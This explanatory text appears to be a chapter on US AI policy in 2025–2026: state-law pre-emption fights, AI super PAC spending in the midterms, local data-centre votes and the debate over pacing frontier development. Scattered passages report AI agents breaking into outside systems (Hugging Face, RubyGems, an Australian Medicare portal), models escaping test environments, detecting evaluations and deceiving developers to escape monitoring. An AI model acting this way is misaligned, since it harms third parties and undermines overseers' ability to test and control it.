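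The first serious attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium on state regulation, which senators were considering in June 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills, so the Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from the bill.

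President Trump tried to override state AI laws another way, through an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal state laws, but he can send government lawyers to challenge them. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan) reports that the order created a Justice Department task force to do this. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws (Settra, 2026, *The Framework Newsletter 3.06.2026*). State legislators still introduced more AI bills than ever.

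Investors proposed replacing state rules on building models with a national approach that would punish harmful uses and rely on existing law for much of the rest. Andreessen and Horowitz presented this as a defence of start-ups, which they called "Little Tech". Fortune (2024) reported their fear that Biden's regulators would crush these companies and push America into a decline like Argentina's. The label does not fit the fight over SB 1047 well, because few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model. But many start-ups depend on large companies' open models and could have suffered if those companies had stopped releasing them.

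Andreessen Horowitz spent $6.24 million on lobbying about AI, cryptocurrency and other matters from 2023 to 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of business influence on government. The group links this lobbying to a December 2025 health department proposal to stop requiring makers of medical software to disclose how they develop and test AI tools. The firm had lobbied the department, but that does not prove the lobbying led to the proposal. Under the proposal, doctors using these tools would know less about the risks to their patients, and patients who sued over a mistake would have less evidence.

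In 2026 supporters of pre-emption began to offer more in exchange for it. In March Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft that would turn the president's order into a single federal rulebook, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026). In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that officials who had spent months dismissing AI's security risks changed their tone after the announcement.

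In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock considered it the best federal plan yet for the most capable models, but thought the harm from its sweeping pre-emption would outweigh the good in the rest of it. Some of its definitions were broader than those in state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an event could count as a safety incident under the draft even if nobody had yet been hurt. But the draft omitted a case covered by the state laws, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

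On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan responded to the criticism by introducing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that welcomed the bill, says it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models. States could generally still regulate how people deploy and use AI. The bill separates models from uses, as the investors did, but puts the models under federal oversight.

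Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that gave AI companies a duty of care and let the government block dangerous releases, while still overriding state laws. Two years after the defeat of SB 1047, senators were discussing a national version of its central duty as one concession in return for pre-emption.

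A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies still thought too little was being offered in return for overriding state laws. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker national ones.

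### The investors and the administration

While Congress argued, the administration had begun controlling AI models without a new law. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that Anthropic disagreed with the reasons for it. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026) confirms that the company withdrew both models to comply. Later that month the administration made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. It was also reportedly furious with Meta for refusing to let officials examine its models before release.

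Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, thought these events showed that Andreessen and Horowitz had a double standard. They had backed Trump in 2024 partly because they expected him to leave AI developers alone. They said they had discussed AI with him over dinner and "confirmed" that his policy was to repeal Biden's executive order and support innovation. Two years later, Masnick wrote, Trump was doing a worse version of what they had accused Biden of, and they had nothing to say about it. Masnick's Techdirt article *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), published a month before the order to Anthropic, made a similar complaint about the administration's plans for overseeing models. The title of 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* uses "decel", the accelerationists' insult for people who want to slow AI down.

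Masnick concluded that Andreessen and Horowitz had cared about access all along. In the podcast, they complained that Biden would not meet them and that the head of the financial regulator had ignored at least half a dozen requests. They spoke warmly of a three-hour dinner with Trump, and Horowitz mentioned taking Trump's daughter and grandchildren to see a magician. These remarks show that access mattered to them, but policy may have mattered to them too, since they also discussed AI, cryptocurrency and competition law at length.

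The alliance also achieved some of its aims. Trump repealed Biden's order and instructed his lawyers to challenge the state laws that investors disliked. Andreessen and Horowitz could argue that Mythos was the kind of development that Horowitz had said would justify regulation. In July, Verdon was still calling the administration's AI policy good.

Masnick's argument about the method of control is stronger. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico interviews in which executives at leading AI companies called the administration's improvised decisions more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. They now wanted formal rules. A statute can define a company's obligations and give it grounds to challenge an official who exceeds his powers. A company that relies on a president's goodwill has much less protection if he changes his mind. Horowitz had reported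 a warning sign himself when he approvingly quoted Trump's remark at their dinner that AI was "very scary".

### Three proposals in December 2026

By early December members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

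Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined her this time. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which SB 1047 never did. Both bills would use independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

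*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, sets out the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs objects that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. She calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, who represents Utah, stresses that her state could keep making its own rules, so she is using a conservative argument for states' rights against pre-emption.

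Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose the attack in the earlier example came from a factory's AI agent instead of criminals. The factory tells the agent to cut its electricity bill, and the agent breaks into the power company's systems and causes the same $600 million of damage. Under negligence law, the power company would have to show that somebody had been careless, and perhaps nobody had. The SAFE AI Act would apparently let it hold the developer responsible anyway.

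This approach puts the cost on a company that can test its models and spread the expense across millions of customers. But it gives the factory less reason to supervise its agent, unless the factory must pay a share. Accelerationists could also revive their objection about open source, since a developer that gives a model away earns nothing from the users whose accidents it might have to pay for. The final text will need to settle whose intentions count. Criminals who order an attack intend it even if the developer does not, so the rule might not help the power company in the original version of the example.

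Trahan is pursuing liability separately through her CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A right to sue would let the victim of a cloned voice demand an explanation, but it probably wouldn't do the same for the translator, whose loss comes from competition.

Beyer says the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still seeking advice on its text. Almost as soon as the act became law, the commerce secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a dangerous model, but most of the other measures would not take effect for another 18 months. Until Congress passes a law, a power company that suffers such an attack will have to rely on ordinary negligence law and whatever its state provides.

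## The Leading the Future super PAC and the 2026 US elections

Election results partly determine whether Congress holds AI developers accountable for harm. In August 2025, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not donate to candidates or coordinate with them.

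Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that at the launch, Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen's firm, warned that without the right policies America risked "ceding the future of AI", along with its economic strength and national security. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) summarises the backers as believing that AI means abundance and that regulation protects established companies and helps China. On this summary, the network has a view about who should write the rules but none about how people would share in the abundance.

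### The donors and their rivals

Andreessen and Horowitz together pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, as did OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Andreessen and Horowitz paid $25 million each, but the Brockmans stopped after paying a combined $25 million. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that OpenAI employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. In June 2026 Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the group becoming "so much of a distraction" and had no plans to give more.

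OpenAI says the company itself has given nothing to any super PAC. In July, some of its employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigns for stricter regulation. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's change of mind. If that is right, this is a good example of what Hirschman called voice. Unlike voters, the critics inside OpenAI had leverage over Brockman, because he had to work with them every day and the company would suffer if they left.

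The founders of Leading the Future copied their method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, is also a Fairshake spokesman. Fairshake used a huge fund to punish politicians who wanted strict rules for crypto and reward friendly ones in both parties. In 2024 it helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio.

A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months after Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs it. Its best-known backer is the AI company Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the network's non-profit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

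| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under one national law | Binding safety rules for leading AI companies |
| Arm that backs Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm that backs Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Best-known backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |

### What voters could find out

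A separate arm for each party lets a network send opposite messages to different voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", the movement around President Trump. In Texas, American Mission promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's donors ultimately paid for both. Public First's arms also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

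Both networks had a reason to avoid the subject of AI. Data for Progress surveyed likely voters in three Midwestern states, Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters of the more than 3,000 people who answered said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate if they knew that AI super PACs supported the candidate. The Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, so the result may exaggerate the effect, but the advertisers apparently didn't expect mentioning artificial intelligence to win many votes either. Somebody who voted for the Utah Democrat because he had opposed Trump was not thereby agreeing to a national AI law, and may not have known that anyone wanted one.

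Leading the Future is a registered super PAC, so it has to name its donors publicly. Public First Action does not have to, because American law treats it as a "social welfare" organisation. Anthropic announced its own donations to the group, but Carson said the group had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave its first $20 million, and the public has no right to a list of those organisations.

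In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) adds that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's donation on elections. This restriction probably matters less than it sounds, because the non-profit could use the donation for other work and spend the money this freed up on elections. By Koltai's figures, Public First Action passed about $24 million to its super PACs.

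Leading the Future apparently discloses less about its spending than about its donors. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that its arms Think Big and American Mission were hiding whom they paid. According to the group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), the complaint alleges that each arm sent virtually all its money to a single company set up shortly after the arm itself. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies were formed in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

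In one filing, for example, Think Big (2026) listed a payment of $257,785 to Lantern Production Consultants, at an address in Sparks, Nevada. The entry does not show which advertising agency, pollster or consultant did the work. Those names matter because super PACs are not allowed to coordinate with candidates, and a consultant who works for both is one sign that they are coordinating.

By October the sums were much larger, at $21.3 million for Lantern and $17.4 million for the other company, Summit Ridge Media Group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's findings. The Intercept put the total at more than $30 million. Leading the Future did not reply to The Intercept's questions, though it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. Nobody has established that the super PAC broke the law, and nobody may do so soon. The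 FEC is a forum in Bovens's sense, with the power to demand an explanation and impose a penalty, but it did not have enough members to rule on complaints.

### The race in New York's 12th district

The two networks spent far more on Alex Bores than on anyone else. Bores, a New York state assembly member and former computer engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could injure more than 50 people, for example through a virus designed with AI. Before signing the act, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting duties and reduce the penalties, which brought the act closer to the law California had passed after the defeat of SB 1047.

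Leading the Future accepted the weaker version but still opposed Bores over the original. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, it spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Including other groups that favour regulation, spending in his support totalled about $19 million. Sledge gives a slightly lower figure for the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores, $21.3 million, which was 42% of their primary spending nationwide.

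Each side accused the other of buying the seat. *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) quotes Vlasto's complaint that Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores he was in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Bores replied that the contest was between two ideologies and had begun when AI donors pledged $10 million to stop him. Carson called it a fight between "two philosophical movements", both with wealthy supporters.

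Bores had worked on AI regulation before Public First spent anything on him, so it is unfair to say Anthropic bought his views. But Vlasto had a point about the future, because a congressman who owed his seat partly to $19 million from one side of an industry would have a strong reason to listen to that side, even if he already agreed with it. Critics who object to Andreessen's influence over AI law should also ask how much influence Anthropic has, even though it asks for stricter rules.

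Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Rogelberg (2026), who quotes the speech in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, points out that Lasher promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores.

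Both sides could therefore find some use in the result. Carson had said a week earlier, "We win either way." In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which favours regulation, said that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash then carried him to within a few thousand votes of victory. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI. Leading the Future's main target had lost, but Vlasto did not celebrate, and said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

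The network may have gained less visible influence over other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly a signal to them. Leading the Future was warning that it would attack anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to defend them. If the warning works, the network's spending in Manhattan can also influence legislators in other states.

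It is hard to tell whether Leading the Future deterred legislators from regulating AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, kept speaking about AI safety after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill. He criticised AI money during his campaign for the state senate and won his race in the same week that Bores lost. By December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills to regulate AI. But there is no way to count the bills that legislators were too nervous to write.

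### The November results

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. By Gage's count, Leading the Future picked three competitive races and lost all of them. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Aaron Flint lost in Montana and Laurie Buckhout lost in North Carolina.

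The network's successes were mostly in safe seats, though Gage also lists Jared Moskowitz's victory in Florida over a Republican whom Public First had supported. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election and ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, another super PAC, but by 2026 the method was no longer working well for Fairshake. Fairshake's spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that backing favourites had raised this figure. Fairshake won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were really competitive, or 56%. Sherrod Brown, whose defeat in 2024 had made Fairshake's reputation, won a Senate seat again in 2026 despite $64 million of crypto money against him.

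Sledge had noticed before the election that the AI networks were holding back. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and the threat to their jobs. Claypool is an opponent, however, and the network's leaders may have preferred to save money for a better year.

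Estimates of the total spending differ. Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, while Gage cites a total of $72.3 million from the publication Transformer's tracker. The difference probably comes from which groups and payments each tracker includes. Even for one race, estimates of the money behind Graham range from $3.2 million in Transformer's figures to nearly $4.1 million in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and $4.8 million in press reports.

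According to Transformer's tracker, groups that opposed strict regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted more of it spent $44.4 million. The second figure includes Public First, the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Leading the Future had much more money available than any of these three groups, but the industry did not overwhelm its opponents with money in the 2026 campaign, and those opponents had wealthy backers of their own.

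### Money, party and issue

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI money threatens democracy. Before the election, a tiny number of companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to groups on both sides of the AI debate. The report argues that such sums drown out ordinary people and lead legislators to neglect their preferences. It favors ending the legal rules that allow unlimited spending.

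Money can affect what politicians do even when it fails to persuade voters, so the November results do not settle this worry, although the best-funded network lost the races it most needed to win. A senator who wins a safe seat with an AI investor's help may remember the favour when a liability bill reaches her committee, and one who fears an expensive primary may never support the bill. The assumption that donors usually get the policies they pay for is weaker. Leading the Future's donors have not got the national law they want, and two of their preferred methods for stopping state regulation, a moratorium and an executive order, have not stopped it.

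The results are even weaker evidence about whether voters rejected AI acceleration, because Republicans with no connection to AI would also have done badly. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans and won Senate races in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina.

The Public First network backed both Democrats and Republicans for their willingness to regulate AI. If that issue had decided their races, the two groups should have done similarly well. Gage names four Democrats the network supported, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. This suggests that party mattered much more than AI, though she does not claim that her list is complete, and the districts differed in many other ways.

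The same caution applies to Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance, the groups with the best record. All ten candidates they opposed in November lost, but nine were Republicans, and Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. The wave cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

South Carolina offers the strongest evidence of a voter revolt against AI, because Andrews made data centres an issue and gave her opponent a memorable nickname. Even there, it is impossible to know whether the result would have been different without the nickname.

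### The votes on data centres

The results were clearer when people voted directly on data centres. Ten states had 41 local measures on them, almost half in Ohio, and voters went against the industry in every one except that of Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes two examples from the news site Semafor. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data centres whose owners want tax breaks.

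These votes avoid much of the difficulty with the congressional races because people were choosing a policy instead of a party. They also gave a voice to people who had no exit. Someone who lives beside a data centre may never have had a chatbot subscription, and cancelling one would not let her escape the centre's noise or its demand for water.

But people can vote against a data centre without opposing AI. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their own area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. Some of them might be happy to use an AI system that runs in another state. The 41 places are also not a random sample, since towns usually hold such votes because a project is coming or enough people already object.

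Accelerationists can also argue that local votes give too much weight to local burdens. The neighbours put up with all of the noise, while any medical discovery that the computers help to make also benefits people elsewhere, who have no vote in Edgewater. Andreessen's argument about the invisible victims of delay would apply here. This is a fair objection to letting every town decide alone, but it does not show that a town should accept whatever a developer offers. The neighbours are being asked to accept a burden for everyone else's benefit, and Perry's voters sensibly responded by setting terms. Such terms partly define how people would share in the gains, which the advertisements did not do.

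Opposition to a data centre does not always decide an election. In Utah's Republican primaries, Karianne Lisonbee tried to make a huge proposed data centre the central issue in her challenge to Representative Blake Moore. Moore won without publicly opposing the project. He said that data centres mattered for national security and that local communities should have a say over water and other resources.

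Surveys disagree about how much voters care about AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a Blue Rose Research survey earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. People can call something a major factor without ranking it near the top, and the exit poll also included data centres, which may worry people more than AI itself does. Opinion may also have changed between the two surveys. It is safer to say that most Americans are wary of AI than that they voted to slow it down. In March, 57% of voters told NBC's pollsters that its risks outweighed its benefits.

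Even if the public did not clearly vote against acceleration, it did not consent to it. No large group of candidates asked voters for a mandate to develop AI as fast as possible, and the network with the most to gain from such a mandate paid for advertisements about Trump. The candidates it backed who won safe seats can't reasonably treat their victories as approval for a policy that many of their voters never heard about.

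In October, before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future's leaders disagreed, saying after the election that they were committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Scott Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's support, two years after Andreessen's firm helped defeat his bill, SB 1047.

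## The argument over slowing down, autumn 2026

While the AI super PACs ran advertisements about Trump, people in the AI industry were arguing openly about whether to slow down. They were reacting to a series of attacks by OpenAI's agents on outside organisations, and to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic.

### What set off the argument

In *Natural pacing through human accountability*, Mathias Biilmann (2026) lists three incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. They reportedly also attacked RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language, and took over a German programming wiki. Biilmann, whose company, Netlify, hosts websites, blames researchers who were training models without strong enough controls.

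In another incident, in June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack sooner. Axios had reported it by 20 July, and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published an investigation on 26 August. An independent report on the RubyGems attack described that attack as "undisclosed". Biilmann would expect serious legal consequences if Netlify's staff attacked a competitor, even unintentionally, but he mentions no fine, lawsuit or dismissal over any of the three incidents he lists.

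On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had also worked at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. The post had over 115 million views within a day or so. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares. He still had a stake in OpenAI.

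Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that models now routinely detect when people are testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

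### Pausing and pacing

A pause stops the training of more capable models for a time, while pacing limits how fast their capabilities grow. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers a pause a blunder if developers later have to resume from a worse position. He prefers the idea of pacing, which would adjust the speed of AI development to what institutions can cope with. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack proposals that supporters never made, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

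An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* popularised the idea of slowing down in August, and OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* finds three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good safeguard. Someone can accept the first two and still doubt the third. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

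On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made slowing down a company rule. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A fixed wait has little effect while progress is slow. If a laboratory needs 90 days to build each model with the help of the last, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 16% longer. If AI cut the work to ten days, the same wait would more than double the cycle, to 24 days. With a 60-day wait, the laboratory could build at most six models a year, however good its AI became. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

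Some people suspect the companies' motives. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) allows that the support for pacing may be sincere but points out that the leading laboratories would also benefit from the extra time. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but investors apparently did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

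### Would accidents slow companies down?

An accelerationist can support pacing. The writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which is the subtitle he gave to *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. He is adapting a soldiers' saying about handling weapons, which means that people who hurry fumble and lose more time than they would by taking care. Rao's support for pacing did not mean he had joined e/acc's opponents. He first published the essay on 13 September, and four days later he published another, whose subtitle says that effective altruism's promise to solve AI safety leaves people with two problems.

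The saying depends on two premises, that haste causes mistakes and that recovering from mistakes takes longer than avoiding them. Suppose a laboratory working at full speed releases a model every three months, with a 30% chance each time of an accident that stops work for a year. On average, a model then takes 3 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.6 months. If the laboratory spends four months on each model and this cuts the risk to 5%, the average falls to 4 + 0.05 × 12 = 4.6 months, so the laboratory releases models faster by being careful.

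But if an accident stops work for only one month, the hasty laboratory averages 3.3 months and the careful one 4.05. The second premise is therefore weaker, because it is true only if accidents delay the developer a lot. If an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, the victim may spend weeks on repairs while the developer loses almost nothing. Even when accidents harm the whole industry, one company may gain by hurrying, because its rivals share the damage to public trust.

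Biilmann wants to make accidents expensive for the people who cause them. He thinks customers will pay much less for software that randomly does harm, and that courts should treat an attack by a company's agents as the company's own conduct. He also expects any route to extremely dangerous AI to involve many smaller accidents. He argues that a company cannot stay in business while it keeps causing accidents, so AI will develop at a "natural" pace without government rules on what research people may do. He suspects autocratic governments would be even less tolerant of a company whose software attacked arbitrary targets, because they could be attacked themselves.

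Biilmann compares two self-driving car companies. Waymo expanded only as fast as it could operate safely, while Cruise launched before it was ready and collapsed after its accident with a pedestrian. But customers did not bring Cruise down by themselves. California issued an order against it, using the kind of government power that Biilmann hopes to need less. The accident also happened in public, and the injured pedestrian was easy to identify.

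His argument also depends, as he repeatedly says, on people holding companies responsible, but that condition is most of what the two sides disagree about. A victim who doesn't know about an intrusion cannot sue over it, and Australia went about three months without knowing.

The weakest step is the assumption that small accidents will come first and teach developers enough. This is plausible for security breaches, several of which have already happened. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well while people are testing it, because a company could mistake the lack of accidents for safety. Buterin's fear that a catastrophe might leave no second chance applies here, because no court could make a developer pay for such a catastrophe.

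### The case against stopping

Eddy Lazzarin, who co-hosted the debate between Buterin and Verdon, argued against a pause in his a16z episode with Theo Jaffee. His employer, Andreessen Horowitz, has money at stake. Tomlin (2026) reports in *A16z's crypto predictions aged like milk* that by late October the firm had replaced "crypto" with "frontier" in the name of its flagship cryptocurrency fund and described the change as a broadening of its focus.

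Opponents of a pause usually rely on two premises. The first, from Andreessen, is that delay causes deaths. The second is that competitors will not stop, so a country or company that pauses will resume in a weaker position. Together they make a strong case against a company pausing alone. They also explain why even an accelerationist who thought AI was dangerous might distrust a pause, since the most careful developers would be the most likely to observe it.

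The premise that competitors would carry on is the weaker of the two, because it depends on what governments agree to and can verify. A successful agreement would make it false. Andreessen's premise leaves out deaths from hasty releases. An argument against a complete stop is also much weaker against a 14-day wait. An opponent of pauses could accept Amodei's rule unless he also showed that small delays do serious harm or lead to larger ones.

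In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thinks many opponents of the August letter disagree with him mainly about how far AI will go. The progress they call fast would be extremely quick by historical standards, but he expects much more. Slowing AI down may do more harm than good if it will be roughly as disruptive as the internet, but a few lost months matter less if it will soon outdo people at nearly everything. He admits that pacing would give some group of people a means of steering part of humanity's future, and that this is worrying, but he would rather look for the safest way to do it than leave the outcome to chance.

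### What a limit would measure

Any limit on the growth of capabilities needs a way to measure them. In November Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and N is the number of words. (Strictly, models predict pieces of words.) A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four words. Better models have lower perplexity. The part in square brackets is the pretraining loss, named after the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

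Under Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until people were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures. His premise is that AI must not improve itself without human oversight while people remain unsure how to align it. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast a model's strength, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

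One problem is that pretraining loss does not measure what models learn afterward, when companies use reinforcement learning to teach them to write code or solve scientific problems. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Laboratories that reached the limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which creates alignment problems of its own. Lorica adds that they could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

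Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call a stock of unused discoveries an overhang. Suppose new methods would normally raise capabilities by two points a month, and researchers keep finding them during a six-month limit. When the limit ends, a company could apply them all and quickly gain up to 12 points. Somebody might also steal the methods and use them sooner. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would be worthwhile unless the harm from the later burst outweighed the benefit of the extra time.

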